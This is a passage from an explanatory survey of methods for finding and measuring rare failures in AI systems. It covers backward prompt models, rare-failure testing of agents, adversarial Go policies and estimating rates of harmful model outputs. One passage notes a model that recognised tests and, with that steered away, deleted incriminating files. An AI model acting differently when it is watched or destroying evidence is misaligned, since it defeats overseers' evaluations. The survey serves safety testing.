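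Another way is to train a model to predict text backwards, as Pfau and colleagues did in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models* (2023). They trained a small model on text with its tokens in reverse order, so it could start from a toxic sentence and propose what might come before it. Its proposals are more natural than prompts found by search because it learned from real text.

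However, a backward model favours prompts that are common, as well as prompts that lead to the target. The probability of a prompt given an output is proportional to

P(output | prompt) × P(prompt)

Suppose prompt A makes up 1% of all prompts and leads to the harmful output once in 1,000 uses, while prompt B makes up 0.001% and leads to it 90% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.00001 for A and 0.000009 for B, so a perfect backward model would propose them about equally often, even though B is far more likely to produce the harmful output when used. If B were a hundred times rarer, the model would hardly ever propose it. A backward model trained on ordinary text has another problem, because it predicts what people wrote before such an output rather than what would make the tested model produce it. The tester therefore has to run every proposal forwards through the tested model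 and use the results to choose between them.

### Whether different prompts give different states

In 2025 Nikolaou and colleagues claimed, in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that transformers map distinct prompts to distinct internal states. They argued mathematically that this holds for almost every choice of starting weights and that ordinary training preserves it. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in existing models and found no pair that shared a state.

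If this is right, someone with the exact activations can recover the prompt. They can try each token in the vocabulary as the first token, keep the one whose activation matches, and then do the same for each later token. For ten tokens, this takes at most 500,000 tries. A company that stores its users' activations has therefore effectively stored their prompts. An inspector could also use the method to check that a recorded activation came from the prompt the developer claims.

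Running a part in reverse helps much less with understanding the model. In most tests the inspector already has the prompt and wants to know which parts of it the model uses. Suppose we replace max(0, x) in the brake controller with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which never gives the same output for two different inputs. Every combination of distance and speed then produces a different pair of activations, so we can recover both exactly. But the controller makes hardly any use of the exact distance for these drives. h2 is 0.0067 at 5 metres and 0.0025 at 4 metres, and a difference this small would almost never change whether the car brakes.

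So the claim doesn't conflict with InversionView. If Huang and colleagues set ε to zero, and the claim also held for the activation they were studying, each preimage would contain a single text, and the samples wouldn't show what the model keeps and what it drops. The method is useful because the threshold groups texts that the model treats almost alike.

The claim also concerns a model's full internal state. It may not hold for a single attention head or neuron, which can easily take the same value on many prompts. Nor can anyone use it to recover a prompt from the written output, because thousands of prompts can get the answer "yes". An inspector who wants to know what would make a model agree to something harmful still has to search for prompts that would.

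Finally, even if every prompt produces a different state, there may be many states that no prompt produces. When Anthropic suppressed the directions for recognizing tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting activations may have been ones that no conversation produces. An inspector could search for a prompt that gives nearly the same activations without steering. If the inspector found one, and the model deleted the incriminating files there too, that would be much better evidence about ordinary use than the steered run. If the search found none, such a prompt might still exist.

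## How can the edge cases of an agent's choices be found?

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. Game-playing programs, driving systems and robot controllers are agents. Action selection is the step where an agent picks one of the available actions, and the agent's policy is its rule for picking. The brake controller chooses by comparing the score for braking, h1, with the score for driving on, 1 + h2, and drives on if they tie.

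We worked backwards from the controller's decision to find every state in which it wrongly drives on. With a large policy, testers have to search for such states, and what they find depends on which states they test. If we draw distances between 0 and 10 metres, no test fails, because h2 is always 0. If we draw distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, with every combination equally likely, about 19% of tests fail. A handful of tests would then expose the fault, but well-trained agents usually fail far less often.

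### Why random testing misses failures

If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that N random runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/p runs.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. The company would have to drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth selling. The researchers found the same problem on a smaller scale when they trained a simulated human figure to stand without falling. Training took about 300,000 attempts, or episodes, and the median trained agent then fell once per 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of showing no falls, and a test of 300,000 would still have a 6.5% chance.

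### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The researchers, at DeepMind, got around this by using failures from training, when the agent was worse and failed often:

1. During training, they record the starting conditions of each episode, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.
2. They train a second network, f, to predict the probability of failure from the other records.
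3. To find a failure of the finished agent, they draw many random starting conditions, use f to score them all, and run the agent on the one with the highest score. They repeat this until the agent fails.

The third step saves effort because running f takes very little compute compared with running the agent. The predictor f only has to rank the starting conditions correctly by risk. If the finished agent is a thousand times more reliable than an earlier version but tends to fail from the same starting conditions, f will overestimate the risk of each one and still choose the right ones to test.

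They tried this on five standing figures and five simulated racing cars. A car failed if it hit a wall on a randomly generated track. The table gives the median results.

| | Racing car | Standing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
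| Time, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time needed to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

A simpler method is to rerun the finished agent on every start that made it fail during training. For the median of the five standing figures, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one of them it found none. An agent can learn to handle the particular starts it failed on and still fail on others.

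### Correcting the failure rate

A search like this picks the hardest starts, so the share of its tests that fail says little about how often the agent fails in normal use. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. They draw an ordinary random start x and keep it with probability √f(x), or draw again if they reject it. After T runs,

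estimated failure rate = Z × (sum of 1/√f(x) over the runs that failed) / T

Z is the average of √f over many ordinary starts, which they can compute without running the agent.

Suppose 99% of the brake controller's drives have an obstacle within 10 metres. In the other 1%, the far drives, the obstacle is between 10 and 50 metres away and the speed is anything up to 30 metres per second. The controller fails in about 23% of the far drives, so its true failure rate is 0.23%, and 1,000 ordinary tests would produce two or three failures. Suppose also that a predictor gives every far drive a risk of 0.25 and every near drive a risk of 0.0001. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.01, so the tester keeps half of the far drives and one in a hundred of the near ones. Of 1,000 tests chosen this way, about 336 are far drives, and 78 of those fail. The tester weights each failure by 1/0.5 = 2, which gives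 an average of (78 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.156. Z, the fraction of all drives kept, is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149. Multiplying the two gives 0.0149 × 0.156 ≈ 0.0023, which matches the true failure rate.

The square root gives the most precise estimate if f is accurate. It keeps moderate risks in the sample, since a start with a 1% chance of failure is kept a tenth as often as one that always fails, rather than a hundredth. An inaccurate f still gives the right answer on average, as long as it is never zero where the agent can fail, but the estimate may take far more runs to settle. If f gave 0.0001 to a start where the agent does fail, the tester would rarely try it and would usually report too low a failure rate. When the tester did try it, one failure would count as 100.

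The method needed 750 episodes to get within a factor of three of the racing car's true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the standing figure, the method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the standing figure saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't identify the best one. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

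### When earlier failures mislead

The method fails if the finished agent's failures are nothing like those of its weaker versions. Suppose early versions of a brake controller crashed into near obstacles because they had not yet learned to brake, and the problem with h2 appeared only late in training. The predictor would lead the tester to try near obstacles, where the finished controller makes no mistakes.

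Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method independently on a controller that had learned to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. Random testing took 10,738 episodes on average to find a failure, about twice the number used in training, while the predictor took 6. On a second road, which had a patch of varying friction, the averages were 22,252 and 36. But the predictor's quality varied a lot, because agents don't improve steadily during training, and earlier failures can become useless for predicting later ones. The researchers therefore also fitted a set of bell curves to the starting conditions of past failures and drew new tests from them. The curves alone took 3,991 episodes on the first road and 4 on the second. Alternating between the curves and the predictor, and updating the curves after new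 failures, took 3 and 5 episodes on average.

More recent work updates the predictor as the agent improves. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train the predictor on the current policy's runs and use its scores to choose what the robot practises next. They mix in some uniformly random scenarios so that every scenario has some chance of selection. They also correct for the extra risky scenarios by weighting, but this can't restore scenarios that the search never selected. Failure rates fell by 59–67% across a simulated walking robot and simulated robot arms under outside forces, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for models that turn images and instructions into actions.

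Training on edge cases can make a network less accurate on ordinary ones. In a small classification experiment, He and colleagues compared two training sets of equal size. The set with more varied edge cases raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on edge cases that the other set lacked, but lowered it from 92% to 71% on ordinary cases. They therefore keep the original policy and switch to the retrained one only when the predicted risk is high, so a tester also has to check the risk predictor.

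Methods that seek out failures also cause many of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe, which is a good reason to use a simulator. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) finds that importance sampling estimates for language models can collapse if the sampling neglects some of the ways a failure can happen.

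### Generating a state from the reaction

Instead of choosing among random starts, a tester can specify a reaction and search for a state that produces it. For example, we can look for the widest margin in favour of driving on when the controller should brake. Among its failures, this margin is

(1 + h2) − h1 = 2d − 2v − 9

The margin grows with the distance and shrinks with the speed. If distances go up to 50 metres, the search ends at a distance of 50 metres and the lowest speed at which the car should brake, just above 25.5 metres per second. At that point, h1 is 1 and h2 is 40, so the margin is 40.

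This is the controller's most confident mistake but one of its least serious, since the car would overshoot the obstacle by only about a metre in two seconds. For speeds up to 30 metres per second, the worst overshoot is 25.5 metres, which happens when the car is 34.5 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 30 metres per second. The two scores are tied there, so a search for confident mistakes would never stop at that state.

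When the state is an image, such a search can end in noise, as it did with the digit classifiers. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had this problem with agents that play Atari games, even after trying the usual remedies. They solved it by searching only among images that resemble the game:

1. Record 10,000 frames while the agent plays, with some random moves.
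2. Train a generator, a network that compresses each frame into a short code and rebuilds the frame from it. Give extra weight to the details that affect the agent's choice, and penalize rebuilt frames to which the agent reacts differently.
3. Choose a target, such as a high score for one action, and adjust the code until the rebuilt frame meets the target.

The targets use Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the future reward from each action. If even the best action has a low Q-value, the agent expects to do badly whatever it does. If the best and worst actions are far apart, the choice matters a lot. The search needs a smooth version of "the best Q-value", so the researchers use an average that favours high values:

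soft maximum = Σ q e^(βq) / Σ e^(βq)

For Q-values of 2 and 0, it is 1.76 when β is 1 and approaches 2 as β grows.

In Seaquest, a submarine game, researchers searched for frames that made the agent favour each action in turn. Many of these frames showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, although the only sensible action then is to go up. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air. When they watched it play, it died mainly from suffocation.

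They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians cross only when it is safe. They then generated frames in which the agent expected a low reward. These showed other cars and traffic lights, but never an imminent collision with a person. The researchers concluded that the agent did not see pedestrians as a danger. When they tested it with pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

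The missing pedestrians alone would have been weak evidence, because the generator learned from drives in which people kept out of the way and might not have been able to draw a person in front of the car. The second simulation settled the question. The generator can also lose details that matter. In Pong, an agent scored 14 on both real and rebuilt frames, but in Q*bert the score fell from 64 on real frames to 31 on rebuilt ones.

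Later generators produce whole sequences of events. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes one that learns the range of ways a system fails, on problems with up to 1,200 variables. Other researchers look for warning signs while the agent is running. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an alarm that responds to a series of unfamiliar observations combined with uncertainty about the next action. It needs only a few successful runs to set up, so it can be used where nobody has recorded a failure.

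### Critical states

A tester can also examine only the states from an agent's ordinary runs where the choice of action matters most. Under a 2018 definition, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds its average Q-value by more than some threshold, meaning that the agent's Q-values predict a much lower return for a random action than for the best one.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, describe two ways this measure can misjudge danger. A car following another at a safe distance, with cars on both sides, has one good action and several terrible ones, so the state counts as critical although nothing is wrong. When a crash is unavoidable, every action has a similar low value, so the state does not count as critical. The scores themselves may also be wrong, as with the brake controller. Its higher score exceeds the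 average by 20 at 50 metres and 25.5 metres per second, but the difference is 0 at its worst mistake.

Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label states from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or not, and trained a network to predict the labels. They then used its predictions to guide a search in which the eight nearest vehicles acted against the car under test. They judged the results with a separate set of formulas for safe driving. In one scenario, the car responded improperly at a median of 32% of moments, compared with 21% when the search used only the distance to the car ahead. A search guided by Q-values did hardly better than the one guided by distance.

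*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the human effort of labelling by using a language model to read a record of a robot's movements, mark the critical states and suggest better actions. But a mistake by the language model could cause a tester to miss the state they are looking for.

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studies a policy that transports passengers, and compares which neurons are active together in critical states and in other states. The groups of neurons overlapped by about 93%. If this holds for other agents, they have no separate module for critical states, so a tester can't find edge cases by looking for one.

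### Finding the most likely failure

A search may return a crash that requires a very unlikely series of coincidences, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's use for ships and identifies a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system as a notable early use.

The tester puts the system in a simulator and trains a second agent to control its surroundings, such as sensor errors or other vehicles. At each step, the second agent receives a penalty that grows as its disturbance becomes less likely, usually the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability. It receives a large extra penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the lowest total penalty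 is also the most likely one.

Suppose a car can be made to crash either by three separate sensor errors, each with a probability of 0.1, or by a single error with a probability of 0.01. The penalty is 3 × 2.3 = 6.9 for the three errors and 4.6 for the single error, so the search favors the single error, which is ten times as likely (0.01 compared with 0.001).

The simulator only has to restart, advance by one step and report whether the system has failed, so the method works on systems whose internals are hidden. But the method needs a probability for every disturbance. Du and Driggs-Campbell used human labels because they lacked good probabilities for the choices of eight drivers who react to each other. Searching for the most likely failure can also miss others. *Dynasto* (2026), on testing driving systems, therefore aims for many varied and plausible failures. It trains an adversary to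 control traffic and separately searches over starting conditions with an evolutionary method that repeatedly alters the most promising ones.

Elaborate searches don't always beat simple ones. MDPFuzz (2022) makes small random changes to starting states. It keeps a changed state if the agent earns less reward from it, or if it leads to an unfamiliar sequence of events. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the tool and found that it usually detected more faults without the check for unfamiliar events, the opposite of the original result. They also found serious bugs in the original code. In one test, the code saved the final states of runs as starting states, so new tests began where an earlier run had ended.

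### Opponents that beat strong Go programs

In a game, one way to search for edge cases is to train an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves instead of assuming a perfect opponent.

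The adversarial program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateur players beat it easily. Its usual strategy is to let KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring, then capture the ring, because KataGo fails to recognize that the ring is in danger. This works even when KataGo examines ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Years of games against itself had not exposed this weakness in KataGo.

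Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had already added positions with rings to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the older design caused the weakness.

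| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | a new trick that gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, 2024 version | larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
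| Vision transformer | rings with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The defended programs also almost always beat the attackers they had trained against when they examined enough positions. But new attackers succeeded with much less computation than the defence had taken, under 5% as much in the fourth row. Most of them used rings again, with differences that a human player would find unimportant. The programs had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general danger.

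Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never see certain positions. They note that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so someone who could generate enough varied attacks might be able to defend against them all. But in their experiments, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. An agent's success on known edge cases is therefore weak evidence that it will handle a nearby one safely.

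Playing strength is a poor guide to how hard an agent is to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a card game that were closely matched against each other but scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because only one such opponent was trained per defence. Training an attacker also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that requires no training and searches directly for game situations in which an agent goes wrong.

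### Rewinding a failure

Once a search finds a failure, the tester has to work out which choice caused it. A simulator helps because it can restart from the same state with the same random numbers, or go back to any moment and continue with something changed.

Suppose the car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The brake controller should brake once the distance falls below 39 metres, but it starts only at 24.5 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 2.8 metres per second. The tester can rewind to 39 metres, force the brakes on, and see the car stop 14 metres short of the obstacle. At 15 metres per second, the controller also brakes too late, at 19.5 metres instead of 29, but the car needs only 14 metres to stop, so it doesn't crash. The share of wrong choices therefore differs from the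 share of drives that end in a crash, and a tester has to decide which to count.

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) used such a simulator to find out why agents behave as they do. In one experiment, an agent walks up a corridor with a floor of grass or sand, then turns left or right to reach a reward. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor always indicated which side the reward was on, and agent B trained in mazes with every combination of floor and reward side.

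When the researchers only watched the agents in mazes like those agent A had trained in, both went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When they moved the reward without regard to the floor, agent B still found it 99.6% of the time, but agent A went left only 53.6% of the time, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A's choice followed it almost every time. Agent A had learned to choose by the floor, which no amount of testing in mazes like those it trained in would have shown.

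Another of their experiments tested whether an agent remembers a cue or uses its surroundings as a reminder, for example by staying on one side of the corridor. The two strategies look the same from outside until the tester moves the agent partway through a run.

In these small grid worlds, the researchers could guess what to change. They warn that finding the feature an agent relies on can be much harder than discovering that it ignores the intended one. The maze had only two possible features, the reward and the floor, but a camera image of a road has thousands.

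## How are rare behaviours of language models found and measured?

Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens are separate tasks. Finding a prompt that makes a language model explain how to build a weapon shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often users will encounter it, since the prompt may be a string of symbols that nobody would type. Even a low rate matters because so many people use these models. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

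### The probability of a rare output

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, has tried to make the second job precise. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity to estimate as

P = probability that C(M(x)) = 1, when x comes from D

D is a stated distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a test that gives 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise. The rate depends on D, so the same model can have a rate near zero on homework questions and a high rate on prompts written by attackers.

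The simplest way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs is to run the model on random inputs from the input distribution D and count the cases. If the true rate is one in ten billion, a tester needs about 30 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 65,536 runs, the chance is about one in 150,000. The tester will almost certainly estimate the rate as zero, as they would if the true rate were one in 10²⁰.

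Wu and Hilton argue that rare behaviours matter because people may run a model on far more inputs after its release than its developers used in training, and some failures may be unacceptable even once. The inputs may also change, and an event that hardly ever happened in training can become common when attackers look for it.

One study tested methods for estimating the rates of rare outputs on a version of the problem small enough to check. It used three transformers with one, two and four layers, and always let the model choose its highest-scoring token, so that all the randomness came from the input. The researchers wrote eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled English words, and drew each token in an input independently of the others. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token. To get the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² inputs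 (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. For each pairing of model and distribution, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 model runs.

### Sampling from the wrong distribution on purpose

Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used for agents, also works on text. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution q and weights each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under D.

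Suppose a model produces a certain word only when the last two tokens of the input are both "z", and D makes each token "z" independently with probability 0.001. The true rate is one in a million. The tester instead makes each of the last two tokens "z" half the time. A quarter of the inputs then trigger the word, and each input that does has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The average over all runs is 0.25 × 0.000004, which equals the true rate of one in a million. A few dozen runs are enough to estimate the rate, whereas plain sampling would need millions.

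The difficulty is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton tried two ways, both of which use gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit. The first method works position by position. It raises the probability of helpful tokens according to

qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) × exp(s/T)

where s is the token's average estimated effect on the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours such tokens. The method samples from this distribution, recomputes the effects on the new samples, and repeats.

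This method can miss combinations of tokens because it treats each position separately. If the model produces the target only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps on average. The second method therefore takes a random walk over whole inputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk spends more time on inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from a prompt search that attackers use to make models break their rules.

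Both methods have to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so they fail whenever the search fails. But the probability of a behaviour can sometimes be estimated without finding such an input. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled number. Nobody knows how to work back from a hash to an input, so no search will find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the chance of that hash by treating the output as random.

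### Recombining activations

For such cases, Wu and Hilton proposed Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which estimates the rate from activations instead of inputs. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the model converts them to logits. It splits each set of activations into a part a, along one chosen direction, and a part b, containing everything else. It then combines every a with every b to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would give the target token the highest logit.

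Suppose three runs give the pairs (a, b) = (1, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 2), and the target behaviour occurs when a + b exceeds 8. The sums are 2, 6 and 7, so the behaviour never occurs in these runs. Pairing every a with every b gives nine combinations, and only 5 + 4 = 9 exceeds 8, so the estimated probability of the behaviour is 1/9. With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations.

The estimate is right only if a and b are independent. If a large a never occurs together with a large b in the real model, the method includes combinations, such as 5 + 4, that the model never produces. The method also saves runs only if both parts contribute to the event. In a simplified case with a rate of one in ten billion, an even split takes about 100,000 runs, but if the event depends on a alone, the tester still needs ten billion. Wu and Hilton first rescale the activations to remove correlations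 between them, then choose the direction of the shortest route from the average activation to the target.

They score an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average over the eight input distributions. Plain sampling would almost always return zero here, so the constant guess, the best single number for all the target tokens, replaces it.

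| Model | Constant guess | Recombined activations | Importance sampling, by position | Importance sampling, by random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach on all three models. Another baseline, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely more accurate than the constant guess. The random walk became more accurate than the position-by-position method as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. On the four-layer model, these correspond to a typical error of about a factor of 5 for the random walk, 9 for recombined activations and 14 for the constant guess.

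These figures make all the methods look better than they would in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a fitted curve. They fitted it using the true probabilities of the other target tokens, which a real tester would not have. With many more runs, the recombination method improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling, so a and b can't be independent enough.

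They are still interested in it because it might be useful in training. If developers can estimate how often a bad behaviour occurs, they can adjust the model's weights to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needs no bad inputs would give them a new way to make the behaviour rarer.

### Climbing towards the rare event

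Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models, input distributions and true rates to test a method that reaches the rare event in stages. They score an activation by its margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the margin reaches 0.

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and find the margin that the top 40% of them exceed.
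2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy around in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below that margin.
4. Set a new, higher margin in the same way, and repeat until the margin reaches 0.

Each stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so measuring a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 stages. No stage depends on a rare event, since 40% of the activations survive each time. Statisticians call this adaptive multilevel splitting. Other researchers had used it on image classifiers, where they copied images. Here the copies are activations, because they can be changed in small steps and text can't.

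The random steps need a rule for which activations are plausible, or they would reach activations the model never produces. Parulekar and Liu fit a Student-t distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, to ordinary activations and use it to guide the steps. The estimate is therefore a probability under the fitted curve, and it matches the model's real rate only as far as the curve matches the model's activations in the extreme regions, where there is no data to fit.

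They also replaced the loss with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so the scores need no fitted correction. The new loss has a setting, α, that controls how heavily it penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises the two about equally, and an estimate that is 100 times too high or too low scores about 16.

| Model | Importance sampling, by random walk | Importance sampling, by position | Recombined activations | Adaptive sampling |
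|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

The order is nearly the reverse of the one in the 2024 results, although the models and target tokens are of the same kind. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The earlier fitted curve had lifted these zeros to a sensible value, and here they count in full. (Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in the recombination method, which improved it.)

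The best method changes again at α = 2, where underestimates are penalised more. Recombination beats adaptive sampling on all three models, by factors of about 85, 10 and 5, because it tends to overestimate. That tendency may make it the better method for checking whether a catastrophe is possible, but someone deciding which of a thousand warnings to investigate would prefer the method that is closer on average.

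Neither adaptive sampling nor recombination is accurate on every token. In repeated tests on selected tokens, the spread of the errors across tokens was a factor of between 5 and about 1,300 for adaptive sampling, depending on the setting, and between 4 and about 60 for recombination. Rerunning the methods with different random numbers barely changed the results, so most of this error doesn't come from random sampling. The worst underestimates were on the hexadecimal strings and seem to come from the fitted curve. On 12 difficult tokens, 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the usual curve, compared with 92% with an ordinary bell curve, which has thinner tails. The share fell to 0% with a version that lets several activations be extreme at once.

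The true rates are themselves estimates. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated rate is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, adaptive sampling no longer beat recombination on every model at α = 1.5. It still did better when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

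Adaptive sampling takes 300 to 400 times as long as recombination and has been tried only on these models of up to four layers. As with steering, the activations it finds may not correspond to any text, in which case part of the estimated probability is for events that can't happen.

### Splitting promising beginnings

The methods described so far treat the input as random and the model's choice as fixed. In ordinary use, a chatbot also picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can get many different replies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a single prompt leads to a bad reply, using a method from simulations in physics and chemistry.

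Researchers start many replies to the same prompt and give each an equal weight. Every few tokens, they sort the unfinished replies into groups, then copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones so that each group has the same number to continue. They split each group's total weight equally among its members. At the end, they add up the weights of the bad replies to estimate the probability of a bad reply.

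Suppose there are eight unfinished stories with a weight of 1/8 each, and one of them has begun to turn nasty. The seven ordinary stories form one group, with a total weight of 7/8, and the nasty one forms the other. Each group gets four continuations that share its weight equally, so each ordinary continuation weighs 7/32 and each copy of the nasty story weighs 1/32. If one of the four copies ends as a toxic story, it adds 1/32 to the estimate. Without the copying, the nasty story would have been continued only once, adding either 0 or 1/8.

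The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, because the model writes every token with its usual probabilities. Poorly chosen groups only make the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier works poorly on short beginnings, which contain little to score, so they group these by the model's activations and switch to the classifier later.

TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, first wrote about a million stories from one opening, with a toxicity rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 stories each, the best versions of the estimation method gave average estimates within 1% to 4% of this rate.

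This result is less precise than it sounds. The reference rate is based on 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. Estimates from single runs also varied by about 1.6 times the rate they were estimating, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude. By Liu and colleagues' own measure, the best version did as well as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples, and the version that grouped stories by toxicity alone did worse than ordinary sampling.

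They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests. Each estimate used 1,024 replies, and the reference came from 10,000 ordinary ones.

| Request | Reference rate | Average estimate over five runs | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 26% |

Two rival methods, which steer sampling towards bad replies and then correct for this with weights, had errors of between 31% and 129%. But the three behaviours tested (disinformation, hate and illegal goods) are not rare. With 1,024 ordinary replies, a tester would expect about 27 cases of disinformation and a typical error of 19% in a single run. The new method's results varied between runs about as much as those of ordinary sampling would for disinformation, and slightly more for hate. They varied less than half as much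 only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the run, so that about six times as many stories counted as toxic, and reused their samples. The better versions of their method estimated the new rate to within about 2%, while the rival methods were off by about 60% because they had aimed their sampling at the old definition. Safety teams often revise their definitions of harm, so reusing samples would save them a lot of work.

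### Methods from statistical physics

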